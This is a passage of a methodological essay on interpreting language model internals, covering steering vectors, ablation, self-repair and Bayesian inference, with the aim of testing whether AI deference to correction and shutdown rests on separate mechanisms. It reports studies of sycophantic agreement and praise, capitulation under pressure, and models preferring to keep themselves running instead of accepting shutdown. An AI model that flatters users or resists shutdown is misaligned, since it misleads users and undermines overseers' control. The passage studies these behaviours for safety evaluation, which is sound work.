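The vector *w* is the *difference in means*. A positive *α* should strengthen the behaviour and a negative one should weaken it. A researcher can also ablate the direction by removing the part of *h* that lies along it, which leaves *h* − (*h* · *ŵ*)*ŵ*, where *ŵ* is *w* scaled to length 1.

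Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers, which average (3, 1) when the model shows the behaviour and (1, 1) when it doesn't. Then *w* is (2, 0). Steering with *α* = 0.5 turns a state of (1, 4) into (2, 4), and ablating the direction turns the original state into (0, 4).

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) gives two tests for whether a direction reliably controls a behaviour. Adding the direction should produce or strengthen the behaviour, and removing it should suppress the behaviour. A direction that passes only the first test can cause the behaviour but may not normally play any part in it. In this respect, steering is more like electrical stimulation of the brain than like a lesion.

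### Agreement and praise

Researchers have used these methods more on sycophancy than on deference to correction. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) asked whether three behaviours share a mechanism. In *sycophantic agreement*, the model repeats a user's false claim, such as 18 − 12 being 5; in *genuine agreement*, it repeats a true one; and in *sycophantic praise*, it flatters the user, whatever it says about the claim. The main experiments used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly when the user gave no opinion, so ignorance could not explain its agreement with a false claim.

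The researchers computed a direction for each behaviour at every layer and compared the directions by their *cosine*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement were almost identical, with a cosine of about 0.99. By layer 25 the cosine had fallen to about 0.07, though it rose somewhat from layer 30. The direction for praise stayed nearly at right angles to both throughout.

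Different directions can have the same effects, so the researchers steered along each one and measured all three behaviours. The figures below are average changes across layers, in percentage points.

| Direction steered | Qwen3-30B: target behaviour | Qwen3-30B: largest other change | Llama-3.1-8B: target behaviour | Llama-3.1-8B: largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 | 7.1 | 0.6 |
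| Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 | 38.8 | 7.9 |

Vennemeyer and colleagues could still steer each of the three behaviours selectively in Qwen3-30B after removing the directions for the other two. They conclude that the behaviours are functionally separable and that reducing one will not necessarily reduce the others.

The evidence for a dissociation is strongest between praise and sycophantic agreement. Steering either one upwards did not raise the other much, although the other had room to rise. The evidence is weaker for sycophantic and genuine agreement. Before steering, the model agreed with nearly every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A single tendency to agree could produce the same results, because genuine agreement had little room to rise and sycophantic agreement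 had little room to fall.

A harder test partly avoids this problem. On questions about common misconceptions, 49.8% of the model's responses agreed with misinformation before any steering, so sycophantic agreement could rise or fall. Steering along the sycophancy direction changed sycophantic agreement 4.5 times as much as it changed genuine agreement. Steering along the direction for genuine agreement was less selective, with a ratio of 2.9. In long conversations where users kept pressing a false belief, steering along the sycophancy direction made the model give in earlier, while steering along the direction for genuine agreement barely changed when it gave in.

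These results make a single variable unlikely, but they don't require a separate mechanism for each kind of agreement. Suppose the model has one internal signal, **a**, for agreeing and another, **t**, for the truth of its answer, equal in size and at right angles. The direction for genuine agreement would be **a** + **t** and the direction for sycophantic agreement **a** − **t**, so the cosine between them would be 0. In early layers, before the model has computed whether its answer is true, **t** would be missing, so both directions would be **a** and the cosine would be 1. This pattern is close to what the researchers found.

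The same two signals would also make steering selective. Let *x* be the model's baseline tendency to agree and *y* be how much a claim's truth or falsity shifts that tendency. The model's overall tendency to agree is then *x* + *y* for a true claim and *x* − *y* for a false one.

| Steering | Change in *x* | Change in *y* | Agreement with true claims | Agreement with false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
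| Along **a** − **t** | +1 | −1 | No change | +2 |
| Against **a** + **t** | −1 | −1 | −2 | No change |

Both descriptions use two variables and fit the same data, as with Ashby and Bamber's cannon. Steering can show that the model treats true and false claims differently, but it cannot by itself show whether "sycophantic agreement" is one of the model's own parts.

Vennemeyer and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their study. They studied only three behaviours, although sycophancy probably includes others, such as emotional validation. Their realistic tests covered agreement but not praise. They also looked only for linear directions in the residual stream, so they do not claim that the model represents the behaviours only, or even mainly, in this way.

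### One direction with unequal effects

Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, obtained selective effects from a direction that was not itself selective. Buchan asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in separate conversations, whether it agreed with each side of 25 topics. The model agreed that cats are better than dogs and usually also agreed with the reverse. Agreeing with both sides is better evidence of sycophancy than agreeing with one, which can reflect a stable preference. The model seems to have had such a preference for books over movies, since it agreed 90% of the time that books are better and rejected the reverse about as often.

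The steering vector was the average activity before disagreement minus the average before agreement. Adding it reduced agreement on the sycophantic topics by 89% and agreement with established facts, such as the Earth being round, by only 14%. Both rates had started above 90%. A test of sycophancy alone would have missed the loss of correct answers and made the vector look like a precise remedy.

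The activity behind the two kinds of agreement varied along mostly different directions, so the model represented them differently. But the steering vector lay almost equally close to both sets of directions, with a ratio between 0.90 and 0.97, so its position does not explain why one kind of agreement fell so much further than the other.

This is a single dissociation, and factual agreement may be harder to dislodge. Unequal starting points alone do not explain the result. By the logistic formula used earlier for pressure and deference, steering strong enough to produce the fall on sycophantic topics would have brought factual agreement below 20%, but it stayed far higher. Knowledge of the facts may have supported the model's answers in a way the vector did not affect. Buchan also suggests that the difference between the two kinds of agreement may develop as the model writes its answer,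 or that a few attention heads may carry it and summing all the outputs may hide it. If the heads carry it, steering them individually should separate the two kinds of agreement.

The gap also depended on the wording of the prompt. In the main experiment, the prompt told the model to answer as a friend in casual conversation. With a neutral prompt and weaker steering, agreement with facts fell from 100% to 70%, compared with a drop of 3% under the casual prompt. Buchan treats the results as a case study of one model because the same method had little effect on a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct.

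### When there is no direction to steer

Giving way under pressure resembles accepting correction more closely than initial agreement does. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B give way under pressure. The models answered trivia questions, faced one of four scripted objections, and answered again. They replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in 42% and 43% of cases.

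The two models were sensitive to different objections. Qwen gave up correct answers 50% of the time when the user just asked whether it was sure and 38% of the time when the user claimed to be upset. For Llama the figures were 38% and 52%. This is a crossover, but the two models may have little internal structure in common, so it is not evidence of two mechanisms within either model.

Aamir and Bin Adil then looked for a direction that distinguished cases of giving way from cases of holding firm before the model began its second answer. In a pilot with 52 cases from Qwen, they computed a direction as a difference in means. A case of giving way scored higher on it than a case of holding firm 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, but the figure fell to 53% on questions they had not used to compute the direction. Each case consisted of 1,536 numbers, and with so many numbers and so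 few cases, some direction will separate almost any two groups.

With the full sample, the best results on held-out questions were 58% for Qwen and 55% for Llama, below the 70% the researchers had required in advance. The same procedure was 100% accurate at detecting whether the prompt contained an objection, so it could find a direction when one existed. The researchers had planned to ablate the direction only if it passed the threshold, so they never tested its effect on behaviour.

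The result does not rule out an internal state that causes models to give way. The state may lie in attention heads, require several directions to capture, or appear only in larger models. The researchers also read the activity before the answer, whereas Vennemeyer and colleagues computed their directions from completed responses. Detecting that a model has agreed is easier than predicting that it will, and a vector that detects agreement may be of little use for identifying its cause.

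### Lesions that imitate aphasia

Some researchers have applied neuropsychology to language models more literally, by looking for damage to a model that reproduces the symptoms of aphasia, a language disorder that usually follows a stroke. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases that lack many grammatical words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. This contrast is one of the classic dissociations, so a natural question is whether damaging different parts of a language model would produce the two patterns.

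*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) searched for such parts in eleven models. The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who had retold the story of Cinderella or explained how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also trained it to recognise the garbled text typical of a broken model. For each model and task, they switched off every attention head, one at a time, and ranked the heads by how closely the model's answer then resembled the target. They then switched off more and more heads together, in ranked order, until the classifier gave the target a probability above 50%, and restored any heads that did not need to be off.

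In 13 cases the search found both a Broca-like and a Wernicke-like lesion for the same model and task. Two randomly chosen lesions of *m* and *n* heads in a model with *N* heads would share *mn*/*N* heads on average. In one case the lesions contained 372 and 228 of 896 heads and shared 220, compared with about 95 expected by chance. Over all 13 cases the lesions shared 517 heads, compared with 165 expected by chance.

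The search procedure accounts for some of this overlap. Heads that had no effect on their own tied in the rankings, and the search always took tied heads in the same order. Without the heads that tied in both rankings, the overlap was 383 against 156, still far above chance.

Overlapping damage therefore produced different symptoms, as it had in Plaut's much smaller reading network. An observer who saw only the answers might have inferred that the model has separate parts for grammar and meaning. But it would be equally rash to infer a shared mechanism from the overlap, because the shared heads may just be ones the model needs to write coherently.

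The effects on other prompts support this caution. Lesions of either type produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 scored answers to new prompts. They still did general damage, so each lesion had a specific effect only on the prompt that the researchers had used to find it. Steering with a vector computed from patients' transcripts worked better, producing the intended type in 67 of 153 answers to new prompts, compared with 1 of 139 for lesions in the same models. An evaluator who finds heads that seem to control deference in one scenario should therefore test them in scenarios not used in the search.

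In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) systematically damaged different components of five small models and counted individual symptoms in 112,426 outputs, rather than searching for a matching patient. Damage to the attention components and to the feed-forward components, which process each token separately, caused at least one symptom at similar rates (57% and 59%). The mix of symptoms differed slightly but reliably. Feed-forward damage more often led to vague or off-topic text, while attention damage more often led to problems with fluency and word forms.

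All the symptoms on the researchers' list appeared, but in proportions largely unlike those in human patients. Some lesions produced symptoms closer to one type of human aphasia than another, but reporting only the closest type would have hidden how poor the match was. Roll and colleagues also warn that damage can put a model in a state it never reached in training. They therefore treat each lesion as a stress test and do not assume that the resulting failure shows what the component normally does.

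### The controls an experiment needs

A selective failure after ablation means little unless ablating something else has a different effect. The obvious comparison is random damage of the same size, preferably in the same layers. In the aphasia experiments, removing a lesion's own direction from the damaged model ended the symptom for 53 of 54 lesions, but removing a random direction did so for 50 or 51. Almost any disturbance would end the symptom, so the first result is weak evidence that the researchers had found its cause. Buchan's result held up better. On a subset of topics, the real vector produced a 75-point difference between the two kinds of agreement, while a random vector produced a difference of only 7 points.

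Trying a range of strengths is also important. In Buchan's experiment, agreement at a strength of 1 was 33% on sycophantic topics and 78% on facts. At a strength of 2, it was 9% and 72%. The gap appeared well before the model broke down. At a strength of 4, fewer than 68% of its responses were valid, so an experiment at that strength alone would have been hard to interpret. Too little damage can also mislead. Roll and colleagues detected no symptoms when they ablated single layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, but they detected some when they damaged several layers together.

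Finally, the researcher has to check that the model still works. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) switched off the 1% of parameters that mattered most across English, Chinese and French. In one model this raised *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. A model this damaged would fail to stop when told to, but it would also fail at other tasks. Switching off parameters that mattered mainly for one language had more selective effects and left the model's general abilities largely intact.

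The check on general ability also casts doubt on the apparent cures for aphasia. Of the 53 answers that lost their symptom after the researchers removed the lesion's own direction, 52 were garbled. In a study of deference, the evaluator should count garbled responses separately, because scoring them as resistance would make any severe lesion look like damage to a mechanism for deference.

### Networks that compensate

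Even a careful ablation can give the wrong answer if the rest of the network compensates for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual sentences. In one example, they replaced the output of layer 18 with its output on other prompts, and layer 20 then contributed much more to the correct answer. The compensation was usually partial. They had trained the model without *dropout*, a method that switches off random parts during training, so dropout cannot explain the compensation.

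In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this compensation for individual heads in several model families. They calculated how much a head adds directly to the logit of the correct token, then ablated the head and recorded how far the logit fell. If a head adds 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between tokens, and sometimes the network overcompensated, so that the model did better without the head.

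Later layers account for only part of self-repair. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number that grows with the size of the stream. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and the remaining contributions count for more. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to this rescaling. The size of the effect depends on whether the researcher replaces the head's output with zeros, an average or the output from another text, so a result that holds for only one kind of replacement is suspect.

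Compensation undermines subtractivity, the assumption that damage removes parts and leaves the rest working as before. Researchers need this assumption to infer a part's role from what the model loses without it. If layer 20 does more once layer 18 is gone, the deficit understates what layer 18 normally did, even though layer 20 and its weights were already in the network.

If other heads can take over from an ablated one, ablation can produce a misleading double dissociation as well as underestimate a head's effect. Suppose two heads both support deference in conditions A and B, but the first has a substitute only in A and the second only in B. Ablating the first would reduce deference in B and hardly affect it in A, as if that head served B alone. Ablating the second would produce the opposite pattern, completing a double dissociation even though both conditions normally use both heads.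 Chater's example of writing on a blackboard and picking fruit works in the same way.

A researcher can look for substitutes by recording which parts contribute more after an ablation, then ablating those parts too. If ablating both the head and its substitute makes deference in A collapse, then A seemed independent of the head because the substitute was compensating for its loss.

Models can also counteract steering. McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, steered models towards irrelevant topics while they answered questions. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes stopped partway, wrote that its answer was wrong, and returned to the question while the steering was still active. It did so explicitly in 3.8% of cases, and smaller models did so less often. If steering has a weak effect, then, the direction may matter little, or the model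 may have partly corrected for the steering.

### Agreement with a user and acceptance of oversight

Agreeing with a user differs from accepting oversight. A model that says 18 − 12 is 5 because the user said so has accepted a claim from someone who may have no authority over it. Such agreement is usually a mistake. Accepting oversight means following an instruction from someone entitled to give it, as when a model stops because its operator tells it to, even if it believes stopping is a bad idea. Training against sycophancy might weaken this deference or leave it unchanged. The studies of agreement and praise cannot settle the question because none of them measured what happens when an operator corrects or stops a model.

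Some steering experiments have used questions about corrigibility. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a set of them. In one, programmers want to replace the model's objective with a slightly different one and ask whether it consents. In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* (2025), a steered model says it consents to having its goals revised. These are statements about hypothetical changes, and Kocielnik and colleagues' results on sycophancy are a reason to doubt that such statements predict what a model does.

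*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (Davaripour, 2026) comes closer. The model read invented scenarios and chose between STOP, which accepted a shutdown, and KEEP, which left a process running. The process was the model itself in some scenarios and a different program in others. The steering vector was the direction in which a small change in the model's activity would most increase its preference for KEEP over STOP, averaged over 24 scenarios, rather than a difference in means. Davaripour then steered the model in the opposite direction.

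The procedure first used a classifier to detect shutdown scenarios. If the classifier flagged a scenario and the model preferred KEEP, the procedure tried five steering strengths and used the smallest that switched the answer to STOP without making the model much less likely to give a valid answer. In new scenarios, this changed 2 of the 84 KEEP answers that were eligible for steering. No answers changed in the 192 control tests, although the classifier wrongly flagged a few of those scenarios.

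Both changes came from the 33 answers about the model's own shutdown, and none came from the 51 about another program's. Two changes in an earlier validation set also came from answers about the model's own shutdown. Davaripour suggests that one direction may not capture every kind of shutdown response and proposes looking for separate ones. The evidence for a dissociation is weak. If it made no difference whose shutdown the question was about, both changes in the new scenarios would still have come from the own-shutdown answers about 15% of the time, and all four changes across the two sets would have done so about 4% of the time.

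The model may also have changed its answers because it was already close to undecided, so that a small push in any of many directions would have been enough. Davaripour presented every scenario twice, with the two options in opposite orders. In all four cases, the model had already chosen STOP in one order, and steering changed the other answer to match. Davaripour notes that the study lacks a comparison with the same number of attempts, which would separate the effect of the direction from the benefit of trying several strengths. No process actually stopped or continued, so the experiment measured a preference between two printed answers in a very small model.

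A more informative experiment would compute two directions, one from shutdowns and one from corrections that let the task continue. It would then steer a capable agent along each direction and record what the agent does in both conditions. Before steering, the agent should defer at a moderate rate in both conditions, so that the rate could rise or fall.

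## Choosing between explanations and wording the claim

An evaluator who has varied the situation, the training and the model's internals may still have several explanations that fit the results to some degree. The evaluator then has to judge which explanation the results support best, by how much, and how strong a claim they justify. Neuropsychologists have argued over this step for decades, partly because Teuber spoke of "conclusive proof".

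### Proof and support

A double dissociation cannot prove that a system has separate mechanisms. A theory can be false even when the pattern it predicts appears, because another theory may predict the same pattern. Henson (2011), in *How to discover modules in mind and brain*, gives the example of an experiment in which people judged whether one number was larger than another. Their response times depended on how far apart the numbers were and on whether the number appeared as a numeral or a word, and the two effects added up. Two separate processes could produce this result, but so could a single process that responds to the total difficulty.

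The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called the step from a fact to a possible explanation *abduction*. Calzavarini and Cevolani, in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*, distinguish a weak form, which picks out hypotheses worth testing, from a strong form, which gives a reason to accept one. The dispute is about when a dissociation gives a reason to accept the hypothesis of separate mechanisms, since few people would deny that it can make that hypothesis worth testing.

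Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked what any method could discover from patients' deficits. For example, a mind that can say or write a word after hearing it or seeing it in print has four abilities. Each ability might have its own pathway, or all four might pass through a central part. If damage to a part always abolishes everything that the part does, a patient who has lost exactly one ability rules out the design with a central part, because losing that part would abolish all four abilities and losing a link to or from it would abolish two. Under this assumption, a researcher can eventually reach the right design in some problems of this kind by always choosing the most restrictive design that is consistent with every patient seen so far. However, the researcher can never be sure that no further patient will overturn it.

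The method fails if a part can be partially damaged. Suppose that writing down a heard word demands more of the central part than the other abilities do. Mild damage may then abolish only that ability, so the pattern of deficits that ruled out the central design is now compatible with it. Glymour concluded that identifying the architecture is hopeless unless researchers already know which abilities demand the most of each part. He did not think cognitive neuropsychology was futile, but he wanted its practitioners to concentrate on learning what those demands are. *Discovery Problem and Cognitive Neuropsychology*, which assesses his argument and a reply by Jeffrey Bub, concludes that the argument needs modification.

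Glymour's advice applies directly to deference, where the pressure in each condition replaces processing demands. An evaluator should use other tasks to estimate that pressure beforehand.

Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone objected in 2001 that the search for dissociations presupposes the modules it is supposed to reveal. They argued that reading researchers with competing theories kept adding criteria for excluding patients whose deficits were not "pure" enough, but never agreed on which patients had pure deficits, and so kept adding modules without end. An evaluator could do the same by inventing a new mechanism whenever a result did not fit, such as one for shutdown under a deadline and another for shutdown without one.

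Davies replies to the critics that cognitive neuropsychology never depended on a special rule of proof. In every science, an explanatory theory goes beyond the evidence for it, so the evidence cannot guarantee that it is true. A double dissociation only has to shift support from one theory to another, as the dissociation between patients HM and KF did for theories of memory. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *inference to the best explanation*.

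This is a good answer to the demand for proof but not to Glymour's argument, because a pattern that two theories predict equally well doesn't support one over the other. Van Orden and colleagues' objection is also serious whenever researchers consider separate mechanisms as the only explanation. Davies acknowledges that this could easily happen when theories were just diagrams of boxes and arrows, since a diagram with a separate box for each task was often the only serious candidate. Simulated networks provided rival explanations detailed enough to compete with such diagrams.

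The philosopher Edouard Machery argues in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience* (2012) that inferences about mental structure are better justified when they rest on dissociations than when they rest on brain imaging. One reason to agree is that a scan can show that a region is active during a task without showing that the task needs it. The same reasoning favours ablating part of a language model over only recording its activity. But an evaluator can't use this general ranking to judge how strong a particular dissociation is as evidence, because that depends on how well each rival explanation accounts for it.

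### Weighing three explanations

The odds formula used earlier for the perception experiment compares two explanations. Bayes' theorem, from which it comes, covers any number of them. If *H*ᵢ is one of the explanations and *E* is a result, then

P(*H*ᵢ | *E*) = P(*H*ᵢ) × P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) / Σ P(*H*ⱼ) × P(*E* | *H*ⱼ).

P(*H*ᵢ) is the explanation's *prior*, its probability before the result. P(*E* | *H*ᵢ) is its *likelihood*, the probability of the result if the explanation is true. The sum in the denominator covers every explanation on the list and makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

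In an invented example, an evaluator considers three explanations of a gap in deference. The evaluator assigns a prior of 0.5 to a single mechanism under unequal pressure, 0.3 to separate mechanisms, and 0.2 to a switch that responds to a surface cue. The evaluator then tests two versions of the model and finds a crossover.

A single mechanism would seldom produce a crossover, so its likelihood is 0.05. Separate mechanisms get 0.6 because they make a crossover likely, though the two versions might also have changed in the same way. The cue-driven switch gets 0.5, since one version may have learned to defer when the cue is present and the other when it is absent. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.025, 0.18 and 0.10, which add up to 0.305. The probability of separate mechanisms is now 0.18 / 0.305, or about 0.59.

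Next, the evaluator removes the suspected cue, an official-looking header that had appeared only in condition A, and the crossover remains. This result had a probability of 0.2 if the header controlled the switch and 0.8 under either of the other explanations.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the crossover | Probability after the crossover | Likelihood that it survives without the cue | Probability after both results |
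|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, unequal pressure | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| Separate mechanisms | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.8 | 0.78 |
| Cue-driven switch | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.11 |

Removing the cue raised the probability of separate mechanisms from 0.59 to 0.78, but only because it made the cue-driven switch less probable. The test did not distinguish between the other two explanations, so separate mechanisms remained 7.2 times as probable as a single mechanism.

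The conclusion also depends on the priors. A sceptic might begin 90% confident in a single mechanism and divide the other 10% between its rivals in the same proportion as before. After both results, the sceptic would give a single mechanism a probability of 0.52 and separate mechanisms 0.42. The evidence would have greatly reduced the sceptic's confidence in a single mechanism but left it more probable than separate mechanisms, a possibility Davies also points out.

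### Where the likelihoods come from

The likelihoods in the example are guesses, but simulations can sometimes supply better figures. Davies takes one from a 2006 study by Plunkett and Bandelow, who made 13,720 random lesions in a network that produced regular and irregular verb forms by a single route. After 126 of the lesions, the network kept at least 95% of its performance on regular verbs and lost at least half of its performance on irregular ones. After only one lesion did the reverse happen. The probability that two lesions drawn at random will form a double dissociation is therefore

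2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720),

or about 1.3 in a million. This figure is evidence for two routes only if a network with two routes would produce the pattern more often, so Davies suggests damaging one in the same way to find out.

Researchers rarely draw their patients at random, however. *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* criticises cognitive scientists for looking for strong dissociations, which are rare and may be statistical accidents, and often ignoring the far more common weak ones. How an evaluator found a crossover should therefore affect its likelihood. If one mechanism has a 5% chance of producing a crossover in any given pair of model versions, the chance of at least one in ten independent pairs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Separate mechanisms would almost certainly produce at least one. A crossover in a pair chosen in advance favours separate mechanisms over a single mechanism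 by a factor of 12, but finding at least one in a search of ten pairs favours them by a factor of only about 2.5.

An evaluator also can't predict anything about dissociations from a theory of separate mechanisms without adding an assumption about what damage or training can change. Davies illustrates this with an imaginary brain with only two locations. If a single route performs two tasks, the probability of a double dissociation is 0.001 wherever the damage is. The probability is still 0.001 if there are two routes that both extend over the whole brain. If each route has its own location, the probability is 0.1 when the two patients have damage in different places and zero when the damage is in the same place.

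If all these possibilities are equally likely, the probability of a double dissociation is 0.0255 with two routes, 25.5 times as high as with one. Learning that the patients had damage in different places raises the ratio to 50.5, provided the routes are in the same places in both patients. If the routes were just as likely to have swapped places, the ratio would remain 25.5. An evaluator who ablates different parts of the same model doesn't face this uncertainty, because every copy has the same layout.

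### A rival missing from the list

The probabilities in the example add up to 1 only because the evaluator assumed that one of the three explanations was true. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen objected to this assumption in inference to the best explanation, because the best explanation anyone has thought of may be merely the best of a bad lot.

Suppose the evaluator had overlooked a single variable with opposite effects in the two conditions, such as the weight on finishing the task in the accounts example. The evaluator gives this explanation a prior of 0.2 and reduces the other three priors by a fifth so that all four sum to 1. The new explanation predicts both results just as well as the separate-mechanisms explanation does.

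| Explanation | Prior | Probability after both results |
|---|---|---|
| One mechanism, unequal pressure | 0.40 | 0.07 |
| Separate mechanisms | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| Cue-driven switch | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| One variable with opposite effects | 0.20 | 0.39 |

The probability of separate mechanisms has fallen from 0.78 to 0.47, although the model behaved as before. The relative probabilities of the original three explanations have not changed, so separate mechanisms are still 7.2 times as probable as one mechanism under unequal pressure. It is therefore safer to report how strongly the results favour one named explanation over another than to report a single probability that separate mechanisms exist.

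The longer list also suggests a better test. If only the weight on finishing differs between versions, a change that raises deference in A should lower it in B. If the mechanisms are separate, a change could alter deference in A and leave it the same in B. If that second result is ten times as likely under separate mechanisms as under the newly added rival, seeing it would raise the odds favoring separate mechanisms over that rival from 1.2:1 to 12:1.

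Adding rival explanations does not always help, because a flexible explanation can fit almost any result. In a dispute Davies describes, some researchers hold that losing word meanings causes *surface dyslexia*, in which patients mispronounce irregular words such as "pint". Coltheart and colleagues pointed to patients who had lost word meanings but still read such words correctly. Supporters replied that people differ in how much they relied on meaning to read before their illness. Coltheart objected that this reply is circular and impossible to refute, since there may be no independent evidence of how a patient used to read.

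The same objection applies to an evaluator who attributes every unexpected failure to some hidden pressure. If the one-mechanism explanation fits nearly every result, it makes no particular result very probable.

### Claims of different strengths

The evidence for a claim about deference has to match its wording. The following claims run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
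|---|---|---|
| Deference failed in condition B | Enough trials, each in a new conversation, with a second measurement if the evaluator picked B because it looked worst | Why it failed |
| Deference failed in B because the order conflicted with the task | Several changes that remove the conflict in different ways, each of which restores deference | Whether A and B share a mechanism |
| These versions differ in at least two variables | A reversed association, with good reason to think that no variable's effect changes direction | Whether the variables belong to one policy or two |
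| Developers can change deference in A and in B independently | One change that affects A but not B, and another that affects B but not A | Whether the changes altered policies or how the model selects them |
| The model has two policies that developers can change independently | A way to bring out each policy in both conditions, before and after each change | Whether the policies use the same weights |
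| Deference in A and in B depends on separate mechanisms | Selective changes to the model's internals, with the controls that ablation requires, and a statement of what "mechanism" means | How much the mechanisms share at other levels |

The DeepMind team concluded that their shutdown environment gave little evidence of a general drive to survive. This is a modest claim, like those near the top of the table. It identifies a likely cause of the behaviour without a theory of the model's parts.

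The claim about independent changes comes from the psychologist Saul Sternberg. In *Separate modifiability, mental modules, and the use of pure and composite measures*, he treats two parts of a process as modules if each can change without the other. The evidence is a pair of experimental changes, one that affects only the first part and one that affects only the second. Sternberg distinguishes this from the usual double dissociation, which is between whole tasks. A task normally involves many processes, so two changes may separately affect deference in tasks A and B even if the model decides whether to obey in the same way in both. For example, one change might impair the model's ability to recognise a spoken order in task A, and the other its ability to recognise a written order in task B.

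Sternberg's criterion also requires evidence that something did not change. Suppose new training raises deference in A by 30 percentage points and lowers it in B by 1 point, with a margin of error of 4. The evaluator can say that the training probably changed deference in B by no more than 5 points, but not that it had no effect there. That 5-point limit is enough for a claim of near-independence, unless deference in B was already so close to 0% or 100% that it had no room to move.

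To conclude from independent changes that a model has two policies, researchers need a way to bring out each policy on demand, as the names did for Alice and Bob. The more cautious claim, that developers can change deference in each condition independently, may still be all a developer needs to repair one condition without damaging the other.

### Shared or separate?

The claim about separate mechanisms is hard to assess until someone specifies what is supposed to be separate. Bergeron's *Functional independence and cognitive architecture* gives the example of recognising faces and objects. Brain damage can impair either ability without the other, although both evidently rely on the same early analysis of what the eyes see.

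Parts that do different jobs may also fail together. Bergeron's example is Broca's area, a brain region that contributes to speech, perhaps by putting sounds into order. It gets information about those sounds from the superior temporal sulcus, so damage there would disrupt its contribution to speech. But Broca's area could still do its own work if it received suitable information from elsewhere, and it may go on putting actions into order. Bergeron calls one system *functionally independent* of another if it could perform its own operation even when no part of the other was working. A language model's means of recognising an order might be independent, in this sense, of its means of deciding whether to obey, even though ablating either would stop the model from deferring.

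Henson also distinguishes processes from the *processors* that carry them out. One brain region may carry out two processes, or the same process as another region. Similarly, two policies in a language model might use the same attention heads, or several heads might duplicate one function. Finding that A and B use the same heads or different ones therefore doesn't establish whether they share a policy.

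Even at one level, the amount of overlap matters. Suppose ablation shows that deference in A depends on 40 heads and deference in B on 30, with 25 heads in both groups. The shared heads make up 83% of the heads needed in B, 63% of those needed in A, and 56% of all the heads involved. One evaluator could accurately describe the mechanisms as largely shared, and another could accurately say that 20 of the 45 heads serve only one condition. The report should therefore give the numbers, along with the overlap expected by chance, which would be only one or two heads in a model with 900.

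A claim of independence should also specify whether it concerns how the model works now or how it responds to training. Davies notes that two pathways can operate independently even though what each learns depends on the other. In one theory of reading, for instance, the route from print to sound has less to learn if the route through meaning handles many words. Two mechanisms for deference could be related in the same way. Ablating either might leave the other intact, but training that strengthened one might reduce the pressure on the other to improve. A developer who plans to retrain the model therefore needs evidence from training as well as from ablation.

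"Deference" can still be a useful category even if separate mechanisms produce it. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (2004) argues for limits on the common assumption that scientists must divide a category in two once they discover that separable parts underlie it. An operator can still measure deference as a single behaviour to find out how often a model stops when told to. But if changing deference in one condition doesn't change it in the other, a developer who wants to repair a failure in condition B has more reason to treat deference in A and B as two things.
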